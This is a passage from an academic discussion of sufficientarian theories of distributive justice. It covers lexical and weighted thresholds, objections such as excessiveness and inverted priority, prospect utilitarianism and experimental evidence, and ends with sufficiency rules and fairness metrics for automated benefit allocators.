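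Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility*, give responsibility a more limited role. Solomon was a heavy drinker who refused his doctor's repeated offers of help, and he now needs a liver transplant. Sunita needs one because of an infection she caught as a child. Davies and Savulescu think Sunita has the stronger claim if their needs are comparable and we can save only one. They think Solomon's fault weakens his claim but doesn't cancel it, and that it weakens his claim only because he had enough control over his choice and refused help unreasonably. A lexical sufficientarian could accept all of this, since Solomon and Sunita are both below the threshold, but accepting it wouldn't help the saints, who have enough in either outcome.

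### How a minimum becomes a maximum

Knight's examples involve a single choice, but Widerquist asks what would happen if a society made such choices repeatedly. Widerquist argues that under absolute priority the minimum turns into a maximum, and nothing is left for anyone to consume above it. If so, sufficiency is more demanding than it seems, because people would not be free to pursue other goals once everyone had a guaranteed minimum.

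His stated target is the negative thesis, but he takes it to include the claim that trivial benefits for the well off can never outweigh a significant benefit for someone badly off, however many people get them. Anyone who gives people below the threshold lexical priority accepts this claim, so the argument also applies to lexical sufficientarians who care about equality above the threshold. It rests on three factual assumptions:

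- Society can give all healthy people enough income.
- Illness, disability, accidents and crime will keep some people below the threshold even if society spends everything it can on health and safety.
- Spending more on health and safety will relieve suffering and bring more people up to the threshold, though never everyone.

Widerquist calls these assumptions reasonable and uncontroversial but offers no evidence for them. The assumption about illness and accidents is the safest, since some conditions will probably remain incurable for the foreseeable future. Whether the one about income holds depends on how high the threshold is, because it is easier to keep everyone from hunger than to make everyone content. But if it is false, relieving poverty will use up resources too, which strengthens his conclusion. His conclusion depends most on the assumption that more spending always helps people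 below the threshold, even if only a little. If further spending stopped helping them at all, society could use the rest of its resources for something else.

Suppose we lower the speed limit by one mile per hour. Drivers lose a trivial amount of time, and slightly fewer people die or suffer serious injuries. If the change pushes a few people into poverty, the government can compensate them with money, but it can't compensate people who die on the roads. Absolute priority therefore requires the lower limit. The same reasoning applies to each further reduction. Widerquist thinks we could stop only when the roads were completely safe, when there were no cars left, or when slower travel did so much economic damage that it pushed more people below the threshold than it saved.

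Widerquist makes a similar argument about chocolate. Crisp thought that chocolates for the rich should never outweigh relieving the pain of the badly off. But transporting chocolate and its ingredients sometimes causes accidents. Widerquist concludes that if we can never choose chocolate over relief from serious pain, we have to shut down the chocolate industry.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has £127 million left after paying for essential services. Raising one person to the threshold costs £1 million, and each further rescue costs twice as much as the one before. Seven rescues would use up the budget, with the seventh alone costing £64 million. If the city stopped after four, it would have spent £15 million and have £112 million left for parks, concerts and other things that benefit people who have enough. Lexical priority requires all seven. If the city received another £128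 million, it would have to spend it all on an eighth rescue, again leaving nothing for the parks. Real costs may rise more slowly, but then the city would rescue more people before running out of money.

The most obvious way to avoid this problem is to apply the threshold only to income, so that society owes people enough money but not unlimited medical care. Rawlsians can restrict their principle in this way because it concerns only how to share the benefits of cooperation. Widerquist thinks that sufficientarians can't, because they care about whether people's lives go well enough, so it would be arbitrary for them to give absolute priority to someone whose life is bad because of poverty but not to someone whose life is bad because of illness. He adds that ignoring health and safety would leave out most of the issues on which absolute priority makes a difference.

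Sufficientarians could instead accept the conclusion. Widerquist says that people who believe consumption above the threshold is unimportant should be willing to give it up, and that their reluctance suggests they don't believe it. This is a good reply to someone who accepts Frankfurt's doctrine, but it is less effective against a lexical sufficientarian, who holds that benefits above the threshold matter, though less than benefits below it. Her position is hardly easier to accept, however, because society would have to keep giving up things she thinks are valuable.

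A third response is to set two thresholds, a lower one below which claims are urgent and a higher one above which special concern ends. Widerquist replies that the higher threshold then becomes the maximum, so the best-off people all end up exactly equal, whereas some sufficientarians expected a good deal of harmless inequality among the rich. Benefits between the two thresholds also still count. If they can outweigh benefits below the lower threshold, enough trivial benefits for comfortable people will outweigh bringing a few people up to the minimum, which absolute priority was supposed to prevent.

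Incentives provide a better reply than any of these. If doctors and engineers can't keep anything above the threshold, they may work less, leaving fewer resources for people who lack enough. Lexical sufficientarians therefore seem to have an excellent reason to accept well-off people's demands for incentives, though Widerquist thinks sufficientarians will find these demands harder to accept than Rawlsians do. Accepting them would probably preserve a good deal of ordinary comfort, but not for people who wouldn't work less without it, such as the retired.

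### Small risks

Lexical priority becomes even more demanding when we apply it to risks. Suppose a policy would raise a million people from 200 to 300 but carry a one-in-a-billion chance of lowering B from 100 to 99. The expected shortfall, which is the size of the shortfall multiplied by its probability, is a billionth of a unit with the policy and zero without it. If minimising expected shortfalls has lexical priority, we have to reject the policy, however small the risk and however many people would benefit.

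Lexical sufficientarians will almost never be able to use their other principles, because those principles only break ties, and two real policies hardly ever carry exactly the same risk that somebody will fall below the threshold. Even opening a library slightly changes the risk of road accidents, because people travel to it. A lexical sufficientarian who also believes in equality above the threshold could therefore never have an opportunity to act on that belief.

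One way to avoid this is to apply the threshold to people's expected level of welfare. Suppose that someone at 200 has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and that death counts as a level of zero. Her expected level is 199.9998, so she has enough, and we can let her drive to the library. But someone with an even chance of 200 or zero has an expected level of 100, which also counts as enough. If a million people each face this gamble independently, about half a million will end up at zero, and this version of the view implies that they all had enough.

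Another way is to ignore very small risks, such as any below one in a million. But small risks to many people add up. If 50 million people each face a one-in-two-million risk of death, we should expect about 25 deaths. A government could ignore all of them and impose many such risks one after another.

Preventive medicine raises a related difficulty. In *Reconciling Subsistence Emissions and Prevention in Environmentally Sustainable Healthcare*, Parker (2026) considers which treatments a health service should keep when it must cut its greenhouse gas emissions. If people already below a health threshold have absolute priority, the service will treat heart attacks but neglect the high blood pressure that helps cause them, because people with mildly raised blood pressure are usually well. Parker argues that people need to be *secure* at the threshold, without a material risk of falling below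 it.

This seems right, but security comes in degrees. A lexical sufficientarian who ignores security will neglect prevention. If she gives it absolute priority, she has to put the smallest improvement in anyone's security before every other kind of benefit. Parker avoids both results by giving people below the threshold weighted priority.

### Trivial benefits

Crisp can choose (200, 99) over (100, 100), because he gives absolute priority only to *non-trivial* benefits below the threshold. If B's one unit is trivial, it has no priority over A's hundred.

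This deals with Knight's figures but not with his objection, since we can start B at 90 and suppose that ten units are not trivial. Crisp discusses a similar case. If we multiply his numbers by four to put the threshold at 100, we can either raise one person from 88 to 96 or raise everyone in a group from 104 to 400. His principle favours the one person, however large the group is. He thinks this may not be as implausible as it seems, because compassion applies to her and not to them. But compassion for someone at 88 explains only why her eight units should count for more than usual, not why they should outweigh 296 units for each of a million people who started only slightly better off.

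Knight, following Nils Holtug, points out that the distinction between trivial and non-trivial benefits creates another sharp boundary. Suppose benefits of up to five units are trivial. A benefit of 5.001 units to someone below the threshold then outweighs any benefit to people above it, while a benefit of five units has no priority.

Crisp's exception also makes the answer depend on how we divide up a benefit. If a clinic can give B ten units at once, the treatment has absolute priority, but if it has to give her one unit a week for ten weeks, no single week's treatment does. Crisp could say that we should assess the whole course of treatment, but most small benefits are part of some larger one, so he would have to explain which ones to group together. The exception doesn't help with the speed limit either, because the people a lower limit saves would otherwise have died or suffered serious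 injuries.

### Agony and minor pleasures

Absolute priority is attractive largely because it stops minor pleasures from adding up to outweigh agony. Huseby objects that under weighted prioritarianism, many small disappointments can count for more than one person's excruciating and lasting pain. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, an employee is suffering electric shocks in a transmitter room, and we can help him only by interrupting live coverage of the World Cup final. Most people think we should help him, no matter how many viewers there are.

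Knight agrees that we should, but thinks we accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. Holtug's example is that we build bridges although we can predict that some workers will die or suffer serious injuries. Opponents can reply that bridges also bring some people large benefits. Knight therefore imagines an airport that must either overhaul its shabbiest terminal, with no risk of serious injury, or replace it, which would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Replacing it would make no difference to flights or jobs. The only benefits would be a shorter queue and more pleasant surroundings for each of ten million passengers a year. Knight thinks it would be right to build the new terminal.

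Our judgment may depend on construction workers choosing to take the risk. Knight replies that sufficientarians can't appeal to this, because they want to help people below the threshold even when those people are responsible for being there. He thinks the transmitter room case misleads us, because we picture one identifiable victim and a mass of anonymous viewers, whereas everyone in the airport case is anonymous. Our intuitions about very large numbers are also unreliable.

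But each construction worker faces only a small risk, which she might reasonably accept for the wages, while the employee in the transmitter room is certain to suffer. If we knew that a new terminal would seriously injure five particular workers, many of us would no longer want to build it. So the airport case shows, contrary to lexical priority, that a small *risk* of severe harm need not outweigh every convenience, but it doesn't clearly show that small benefits can outweigh agony.

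Zameska (2020) defends lexical priority with an example from Benbaji. A hundred thousand young people have a disease that will kill them in two days. We can either cure one of them or give all of them one very pleasant day, and the pleasant days would contain more welfare in total. Zameska finds it deeply counterintuitive to choose the pleasant days. But all of these people are below the threshold, so giving people below it priority over people above it doesn't settle the choice. Zameska reaches his conclusion by giving absolute priority to lifting people *over* the threshold, which means that a tiny gain near it can outweigh enormous gains far below it. He admits that this is deeply counterintuitive too, and prefers it partly because his theory does better on questions about how many people should exist.

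Crisp faces the same problem below his threshold. He imagines a choice between releasing one person from a torture chamber and relieving the migraines of several thousand people who are just short of having enough. He replies that his principle can give the size of a benefit so much weight that we should release the torture victim. This is sensible, but giving extra weight to large benefits could also justify helping the employee rather than the football fans. We then wouldn't need absolute priority for people below the threshold.

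Many philosophers have tried to develop such an alternative, often called limited aggregation. Roughly, we may add up people's benefits only if each benefit is large enough relative to what is at stake for the person with the strongest claim. In *Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, Ehlert (2025) gives two cases that support it. Many people think that curing any number of half-hour headaches, even 40 million, could not outweigh curing one person's life-threatening cancer. But it seems reasonable to treat two people with broken arms instead of one with a broken leg.

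Limited aggregation explains why we should help the employee in the transmitter room. It also lets us choose (200, 99) over (100, 100), because A's loss of 100 units is clearly large enough to compete with B's gain of one. Sufficientarians who are worried about agony can therefore get much of what they want without absolute priority.

Philosophers have also tried to limit aggregation with thresholds. Ehlert defends a proposal by Erik Gustavsson and Niklas Juth that divides patients into the worst off, the moderately badly off and the best off. Benefits for the best off can never outweigh benefits for the worst off, but all other trade-offs are possible. This leads to a circle:

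- Large benefits for 100,000 moderately badly off people come before a minor benefit for one of the worst off.
- Even larger benefits for a billion of the best off come before the benefits for the moderately badly off.
- The minor benefit for one of the worst off comes before the benefits for the best off.

Ehlert answers that this isn't a ranking from better to worse, because which group has priority depends on what else we could do. If all three options are available, we can help the moderately badly off. But a health service that compared only two options at a time could keep switching between options for ever. Ehlert also accepts that the proposal may leave little or nothing for the best off, though he expects health services to balance it against other principles. He even thinks it is good that the best off get nothing while resources are scarce. In health care, resources are nearly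 always scarce, so this comes close to the maximum that Widerquist warned about.

### Setting priorities in health care

Sufficiency already has a place in many health systems. Davies and Savulescu cite the basic packages of care that all insurance plans must include in countries with universal coverage. But a government that guarantees a basic package needn't keep spending on it until no further improvement is possible.

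Timmer (2024), in *The sufficiency theory of justice and the allocation of health resources*, argues that a high threshold would make health spending rise uncontrollably and leave too little for other important goods. A low threshold would make costs easier to control, but people above it might have to rely on charity or their own money for care they need. Absolute priority makes both problems worse. Davies and Savulescu want a low threshold, set at things like avoiding severe pain and being able to form and pursue plans. They give it strong but not absolute weight, because absolute weight would mean abandoning many people with considerable health needs.

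Several governments give severe illness extra weight but not absolute priority. According to Ehlert, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the UK accept a higher cost for the same health benefit when a patient's condition is more severe. Under lexical priority, there would be no limit on what they should pay to help someone below the threshold as long as anything could still be taken from people above it. Holm Bodin (2025), in *Measuring need, not ranking suffering*, reports that Juth and others interpret severity as a prioritarian idea, which doesn't require a threshold. These policies can't settle what justice requires, but they show that a health service can favour the worst off and still limit what it will pay.

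Zameska suggests that sufficiency would support moving money from slightly extending elderly people's lives to treating young people's mental illness. He says elderly people have usually had a sufficiently long life, although they would still be entitled to palliative care. This sounds reasonable when the extra life is short and the treatment is effective. But suppose an operation would give an 80-year-old ten more healthy years, and the same money would ease a young person's depression only slightly. If the 80-year-old has had enough and the young person hasn't, absolute priority still requires us to spend the money on the young person.

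## Views that combine a threshold with other principles

Some health services pay more for the same benefit when a patient is severely ill, which gives the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority. Several philosophers and economists want a theory of justice that does something similar while keeping a threshold. Some give people below the threshold absolute priority and add a second principle for everyone else. Others allow large enough gains above the threshold to outweigh losses below it.

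### Three people and one benefit

Suppose P is at 20, Q is at 95 and R is at 150, with the threshold at 100. We have resources that could raise P by 60 units, Q by 5 or R by 300, but we can't divide them. The table shows how much each choice improves the outcome under seven rules. Each rule has its own scale, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | P gains 60 | Q gains 5 | R gains 300 | Who gets help |
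|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0 | 1 | 0 | Q |
| Total shortfall | 60 | 5 | 0 | P |
| Total benefit | 60 | 5 | 300 | R |
| Weight of *w* on units below 100 | 60*w* | 5*w* | 300 | P if *w* is above 5, R if it is lower |
| Prioritarianism, square roots | 4.47 | 0.25 | 8.97 | R |
| Prioritarianism, logarithms | 1.39 | 0.05 | 1.10 | P |
| Prioritarianism with a shift at 100 | 330 | 6.1 | 110 | P |

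The last row uses the curve that illustrated the shift thesis, on which the weight of a unit falls steeply up to 100 and gently after that. Only the headcount rule helps Q. The two prioritarian rules without a threshold disagree. The logarithmic one helps P because logarithms measure proportional gains, and P's level would quadruple while R's would triple. So a prioritarian can help P without a threshold if the curve is steep enough.

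Now suppose P can gain only one unit, we can no longer help Q, and R can still gain 300. A rule that gives lexical priority to people below 100 still helps P. The weighted rule helps P only if *w* is above 300. The square roots, the logarithms and the curve with a shift all favour R, by 8.97 to 0.11, 1.10 to 0.05 and 110 to 8.2 respectively.

A prioritarian could imitate the lexical verdict with a very steep function. With −1/*w*², where *w* is now a person's level, P's one unit adds 0.000232 and R's 300 units add only 0.000040. No gain to R could outweigh P's unit, since everything above 150 adds only 0.000044 in total. But six people like R, each gaining 300, would together outweigh P's unit, by 0.000237 to 0.000232, whereas under lexical priority even a billion of them would not.

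### Absolute priority, then something else

Crisp argued that sufficiency is better than priority partly because prioritarians let small benefits to the very well off add up. In *Priority or Sufficiency …or Both?*, Brown (2005) accepts Crisp's objections to the particular prioritarian views Crisp considered, but proposes another version that escapes them. Knight cites Brown for the idea that sufficientarians can give priority to the worse off above the threshold as well as below it.

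The combined rule uses the two scores that any lexical threshold needs. The main score ignores everything above 100, and it ranks helping P higher in both of the choices above. The second score breaks ties by adding up the square roots of people's actual levels. When everyone has enough, it ranks (250, 160) above (300, 110), by 28.46 to 27.81. In Crisp's example, the rule also prevents chocolates for 15,000 very happy people from outweighing relief for ten people who are badly off, provided the threshold is below the happy people's level.

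Casal's sufficiency-constrained luck egalitarianism instead puts responsibility second, after sufficiency. Suppose A is at 300 and B is at 110. The difference is unjust if A inherited it, but may be fair if B chose to work much less. If B's choices have left her at 60, though, she still has a claim to be brought up to 100. Casal's principle doesn't rank P and Q, because neither gives everyone enough, so it needs a further rule about shortfalls.

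*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* adds an upper limit to the sufficiency threshold by drawing on limitarianism, Ingrid Robeyns's view that people can have too much. On this combined view, the gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 might not matter, while the gap between $15,000 and $1 million does, even if $15,000 is just enough. When resources are finite, the sufficiency threshold alone implies some upper limit. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to two, nobody can have more than 12. But that limit is very loose, since it allows one person to have six times as much as each of the others.

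### When the number of people can change

All of these rules compare outcomes in which the same people exist. In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (2021), Bossert, Cato and Kamaga extend lexical sufficiency to choices that affect how many people will exist. They use a critical level, which is the level of lifetime well-being at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

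The simplest version uses the threshold itself as the critical level. Each person below 100 gets a score of *g*(level) − *g*(100), which is negative, where *g* is a function that gives priority to the worse off below 100. The outcome with the higher total is better. If the totals are equal, we compare the same differences for people at or above 100. For a fixed population, this is much like the previous rule, and it helps P.

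The generalised version replaces *g*(100) with two constants, one for each step:

- Below the threshold, each person counts for *g*(level) − δL, where δL is at least as high as *g* gets below 100.
- At or above the threshold, each person counts for *g*(level) − δH, where δH is the value of *g* at the critical level. This total matters only when the first step is a tie.

Raising δL adds a fixed penalty for every person who lacks enough, however small the shortfall. If *g* is the square root function, *g*(100) is 10. When δL is also 10, the rule ranks helping P higher. When δL is 15, the total below the threshold is −11.3 if we help P and −10.5 if we help Q, so the rule ranks helping Q higher. As the penalty grows, the ranking approaches Frankfurt's headcount, and the inverted priority objection applies again. Bossert and colleagues also describe a narrower class of rules that count equalising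 transfers as improvements even across the threshold. This class does not have the headcount as a limit.

The critical level can't be below the threshold if people below the threshold have absolute priority and it is always better to benefit some people and harm nobody.

1. (80, 90) is better than (80, 80), because one person is better off and nobody is worse off.
2. (80, 80) is exactly as good as (80), because adding a person at 80 makes no difference. So (80, 90) is better than (80).
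3. By absolute priority, what is better for the group below 100 settles the matter, whoever else exists. So (80, 90, 100) is better than (80, 200, 200).

But the second of these outcomes is much better for two people and worse for none.

Setting the critical level above the threshold also makes it possible to avoid two conclusions that trouble population ethicists. One is Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. The other is Gustaf Arrhenius's sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add a larger number of people with good ones. Bossert and colleagues show that their rule avoids both if the threshold is exactly at the level of a neutral life and the critical level is above it. But this creates a problem for sufficientarians, because anyone whose life is barely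 worth living then has enough, which is very far from Frankfurt's idea of contentment.

### Knight's weighted sufficientarianism

None of these lexical views answers the excessiveness objection. Knight suggests that sufficientarians should give up lexical priority and treat having enough as one goal to weigh against others. In the version that interests him most, a distribution is more just the more it brings people to the threshold or close to it, the more total benefit it contains, the better off it makes the worse off, and the more it reflects what people are responsible for. None of these four considerations always outweighs the others. This view allows us to side with the saints and to prefer (200, 200, 99) to (300, 100, 100).

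Whether it actually does so depends on the weights. Knight illustrates this with a crude version on which a unit above the threshold is worth 1 and a unit below it is worth 101:

(200, 99): 100 × 1 + 199 × 101 = 20,199

(100, 100): 200 × 101 = 20,200

The second outcome scores one point higher, so A loses 100 units so that B can have one, just as under lexical priority. But the weight of 101 is not excessive in every case. When R can gain 300 units and P can gain one, R's gain counts for more.

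Knight points out that a weighted sufficientarian has to justify three things: a curve that sets how much more a benefit matters when it goes to someone worse off, which prioritarians also need; a threshold, which all sufficientarians need; and the weight of reaching the threshold relative to the priority the curve already gives the worse off. The lexical view does not need this weight. A weighted sufficientarian who cares about responsibility also needs a function for it, as do prioritarians who care about it.

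These choices depend on one another. In the original example, helping P requires gains below the threshold to have a weight of more than 5 if we add up units, just over 2 if we add up square roots, and no extra weight if we use logarithms. We can't say whether a weight is reasonable until we know which curve it goes with, and a steeper curve can often have the same effect as extra weight.

### Does the threshold add anything to priority?

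A prioritarian may therefore suspect that weighted sufficiency is only a complicated way of expressing her own view. Benbaji reads the positive claim of sufficiency as prioritarian, except that it gives special importance to benefiting people only when they are badly off. He also notes in *Sufficiency or Priority?* that priority runs out under prioritarianism too, at a level of perfect bliss that nobody could exceed. On his weak form of sufficientarianism, it runs out at a lower level, so the two views have the same structure but differ over where priority ends.

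The suspicion is right about one way of adding a threshold but wrong about another. In the first, the threshold changes the *slope*, so that units below it count for more than units above it. The curve with a shift at 100 is an example. It always rises, and each further unit counts for less than the one before, so it meets the formal definition of a prioritarian function even with the corner at 100. Any equalising transfer that a prioritarian would approve of is also an improvement on this view, and rounding off the corner would barely change the view's implications.

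A threshold can also carry a *bonus*, a fixed amount of value for each person who reaches it. Suppose we add up square roots and give a bonus of 1 for each person with enough. If one person is at 100 and another is at 20, moving one unit from the first to the second adds 0.06 to the sum of the square roots but loses the bonus, so the transfer makes things worse. No prioritarian can agree with that, so this version is clearly distinct from prioritarianism. But it has the same problem as headcounts, because a bonus of more than 8.71 would lead us to help Q instead of P or R. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, also prove that a rule combining shortfalls with such a bonus must jump at the threshold. Even if someone is only slightly below 100, raising them to 100 improves the outcome by the whole bonus.

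When benefits are measured on a single scale, a weighted view is more vulnerable to the inverted priority and no-threshold objections the more its recommendations differ from those of prioritarianism. A weighted view that avoids both objections completely makes the same recommendations as prioritarianism and differs only in the explanation for them.

Explaining the bend at 100 may still be worthwhile. A prioritarian who prefers logarithms to square roots can usually say little in defence of her choice except that it fits her judgments about cases. A sufficientarian can explain the bend by a satiable reason, such as the reason to end someone's hunger. Casal makes the related point that two kinds of reason might apply at once to someone below the threshold, a prioritarian one that depends on how badly off she is and a sufficientarian one that weakens as her need is met.

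The best case for a real difference between these views and prioritarianism comes from giving up the single scale of welfare. Suppose two people are both at 120 on that scale. One is hungry but has a wonderful family, and the other eats well but is lonely. We can give ten units to either of them, by feeding the first or finding company for the second. A prioritarian about overall welfare has no preference. Someone who thinks, with Casal, that sufficiency protects people from particular harms may think it more urgent to feed the first. The prioritarian can reply that the ten units already include everything bad about hunger, but then she denies that hunger has special urgency. She can instead apply her curve to each good separately, but then she has to explain why the curve should be steeper for food than for company. The likely explanation is that people need a certain amount of food.

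This gives sufficientarians a distinctive claim but not a complete theory. Vandamme calls Shields's view "distinct yet partial" for the same reason. The other weighted views tend to fill the gap with prioritarianism. If they use a single scale, the threshold then mostly serves to justify the shape of the weighting curve.

### Prospect utilitarianism

Hun Chung, who argued that Frankfurt's doctrine has to take on prioritarian commitments, has since proposed prospect utilitarianism, a view with a threshold but no distributive principle. It maximises total utility, and the threshold comes from the way people's utility depends on their resources. Each person has her own threshold, the amount she needs to function adequately as a normal human being. Her utility follows a curve that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people respond to gains and losses.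 Each further unit of resources adds more utility than the last until she reaches her threshold, and less than the last after that. A loss also lowers her utility more than an equal gain raises it.

One curve of this shape gives a person with *x* units of resources a utility of √(*x* − 100) above the threshold and −2√(100 − *x*) below it. Ten more units then add 6.32 to the utility of someone who has 90, 1.16 for someone who has 20 and 0.67 for someone who has 150. The view favours people below the threshold over people above it, and among those below, it favours whoever is closest to it. Cato and Chung list four attractions of the view: when there isn't enough for everyone, it gets as many people as possible over the threshold; after that, it gives priority to the worse off; it explains why the gap between the rich and the super-rich hardly troubles us; and its rankings have no sudden jumps.

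Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’*, objects to the preference for people near the threshold. Josiah is moderately far below adequate functioning, and treatment would bring him much closer to it without getting him there. Kate will die without treatment, and with it she would be as well off as Josiah is now. If treatment would raise Kate from 0 to 45 and Josiah from 45 to 90, then on the curve above her utility would rise by 5.17 and his by 8.51, so we would have to help Josiah and let Kate die. Chung could deny that Kate gains so little utility from surviving, but then her curve would no longer have the shape that his theory requires.

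Davies also asks what period the threshold covers. If it covers only how people are functioning now, we would treat Hamza, whose illness will clear up by itself within a month, rather than prevent a disease that will permanently disable Ilse in a year. If it covers a whole life and the threshold is 80 years, we should save a 60-year-old who would then live to 80 rather than a ten-year-old who would live only to 30. Each would gain 20 years, but only the 60-year-old would reach the threshold.

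His most damaging criticism is that prospect theory gives no reason to expect everyone's curve to turn at adequate functioning, as Chung's argument requires. Kahneman and Tversky measured gains and losses from whatever reference point a person has, often what she already owns. They remarked that the same wealth can be poverty for one person and riches for another. If someone's reference point is a life of luxury, her curve is steepest just below luxury, and a utilitarian may have to help her before a poor person who has grown used to having little. Chung has said that readers who reject his psychological assumptions could treat his argument as a refutation of utilitarianism. Davies thinks this may be too strong, since a utilitarian could give up egalitarianism instead.

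The remaining dispute is over why anyone needs this theory in place of sufficiency. Chung mainly objected that sufficientarians can't explain why we should save some people in a lifeboat rather than share supplies equally and let everyone die. Cato and Chung argue that views that prioritize the worse off below the threshold imply an equal division, but their proof treats units of resources as units of welfare. Davies has the stronger argument because a share too small to keep someone alive may be no benefit, like Frankfurt's forty-first unit.

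The other complaint was discontinuity. Davies accepts that outcomes which are almost the same in *every* relevant way should be almost equally good, but he denies that this must be true of outcomes with almost the same welfare, since they could differ in how much autonomy people have. Cato and Chung reply that we can't measure well-being precisely, and a small error could completely change a ranking with jumps. This is a good reason not to attach large consequences to a threshold in practice, but it is less clearly a reason to think that there are no jumps. If we know only that someone is equally likely to be at 99 or 101, we can count half the bonus for reaching 100, and small errors will matter less.

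### What people choose

Much of this argument appeals to our judgments about cases, so what people choose in experiments is relevant. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran the best-known experiments, described in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. They put students in the United States, Canada and Poland into groups of five and asked each group to agree on a principle for distributing income. The students did not know which income class they would end up in, and the principle affected how much money each of them took home.

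The students could maximise the lowest income, as Rawls's theory suggests, or maximise the average income. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum or while limiting the gap between top and bottom. A group that wanted a minimum had to say how high it should be. Of about 80 groups, more than three quarters chose to maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum. About one in eight chose the average alone, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income. (Researchers have since used similar methods to ask about principles for AI assistants.)

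The popular principle looks like lexical sufficiency with the total-benefit reading above the threshold. It excludes any distribution that leaves someone below the minimum, but places no limit on how people share the rest. But the groups chose the minimum themselves, with the possible distributions in view, so they could set it at a level that required little sacrifice. The list of principles included nothing like Knight's weighted view. The students were also choosing for themselves under uncertainty, and someone who cares only about her own prospects might want a minimum as a kind of insurance.

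More recent German studies remove that motive by asking people to judge other people's shares. In *Need, Equity, and Accountability* (2022), Alexander Max Bauer and colleagues asked an online sample of German adults to divide firewood between two imaginary people, who differed either in how much wood they needed for heating or in how much they could chop. Participants gave the needier person more than she had contributed, but gave less to people responsible for their own disadvantage. This fits a view that weighs need against responsibility better than one that always puts need first.

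Arne Robert Weiß, Bauer and Stefan Traub reported a stranger result in *Needs as Reference Points* (2017). Participants rated how just it was for the state to leave someone with housing at different levels of adequacy. Their ratings rose slowly when the person was far below what she needed, quickly as she approached it, and slowly again above it. This curve has the same shape as Chung's, but it describes people's judgments of justice rather than the utility of housing. It suggests that the intuition behind the headcount rule is more widespread than we would expect from its reputation among philosophers.

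Popularity is some evidence about premises. A critic who calls a verdict obviously absurd needs an argument if most people accept it. Popularity also affects whether a policy will last, and it matters to Timmer's proposal that citizens should choose a threshold by a fair procedure. But it can't show that a principle is correct, because people may not have noticed what the principle implies in other cases. Someone who likes a guaranteed minimum may never have considered giving up 100 units of one person's welfare to add one unit to another's. The housing ratings are another example, since probably few of the people who gave them would say, on reflection, that a homeless person's first improvements hardly matter.

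The table shows which of the main objections apply to each combined view, and includes Frankfurt's doctrine and prioritarianism for comparison. "Exposed" means that the objection applies to the view, and "met" means that the view avoids it.

| View | Indifference | Inverted priority | No threshold | Arbitrariness | Excessiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's doctrine, with the headcount rule | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
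| Lexical sufficiency, then priority | Met | Met | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Sufficiency-constrained luck egalitarianism | Met for unchosen inequality | Depends on its rule for shortfalls | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Critical-level sufficientarianism | Met if *g* favours the worse off above 100 | Met, unless there is a large penalty for lacking enough | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Weighted sufficientarianism | Met if it includes priority above 100 | Met, unless there is a large bonus for reaching 100 | Exposed if the weight drops at 100 | Exposed | Depends on the weight |
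| Prioritarianism with a shift | Met | Met | Mostly met | Exposed | Depends on the curve |
| Prospect utilitarianism | Partly met | Exposed | Met | Exposed | Depends on the curve |
| Prioritarianism | Met, except for unfairness that depends on comparison | Met | Does not apply | Applies to the curve instead | Depends on the curve |

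## Sufficiency as a rule for an automated allocator

Governments have to estimate how well off people are, whereas philosophers can stipulate it in their examples. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests to target social programmes. These tests predict how poor a household is from facts that officials can check, such as what its house is made of. Some governments now use machine learning as well. The resulting allocator is an automated system that decides who receives a limited supply of benefits.

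An allocator applies one rule to every case, so it repeats the same mistakes. A rule is safe if errors in the threshold, the measurements or the budget cause only limited harm. The best rule for someone who knows all the facts may not be the safest.

### Writing sufficiency as a formula

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, separate predicting what people have from deciding who gets what. They state sufficiency as a rule for the decision. An agency gives someone a resource if and only if she needs it, meaning that she would otherwise be below the threshold. An employment office, for example, would reserve its training places for jobseekers whose resources are below a threshold. This rule determines who is eligible, but not whom to choose when there are too few places, as is usually the case.

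Sufficiency is fully achieved when everyone is above the threshold. Since no real system achieves this, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, measure how close a system comes by the share of people above the threshold, which is the headcount rule in another form. They note that a high share can hide discrimination. In their example, 95 percent of people reach the threshold, but the remaining 5 percent all belong to one group. They therefore propose also checking that roughly the same share of every group is above the threshold.

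Comparing the groups' average levels would not work. Suppose 95 percent of one group are at 101 and the rest are at 20, while 95 percent of a second group are at 99 and the rest are at 200. The averages are about 97 and 104, so the second group appears to have enough and the first does not, although 95 percent of the first group have enough and only 5 percent of the second do.

An allocator could also equalise the shares by making the more successful group worse off. To avoid this, Hertweck and colleagues consider a suggestion by Brent Mittelstadt and others to require a minimum share in each group, such as 90 percent, instead of equal shares.

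Either check would catch the example in which one group makes up the whole 5 percent, but neither measures how far below the threshold people are. Hertweck and colleagues defend this omission with a case in which half a pill cures nobody. As with the headcount rule, that defence fails for goods that come in degrees.

### What people and language models choose

Designers could ask people which principle an AI system should follow. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, did this in five studies with 2,508 participants. They used Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise a group's total harvest of trees or concentrate on helping players with poor fields. People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than people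 who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did.

Neither option included a threshold, so the studies don't show whether people would want one. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered their students a guaranteed minimum, most groups chose it.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a survey in six languages that presents people with 27 choices about who should receive scarce humanitarian aid, and a small model designed to learn from their answers. So far, Nowak has trained the model only on invented participants, to check that it can recover the preferences he gave them, so the results don't yet show what real people prefer.

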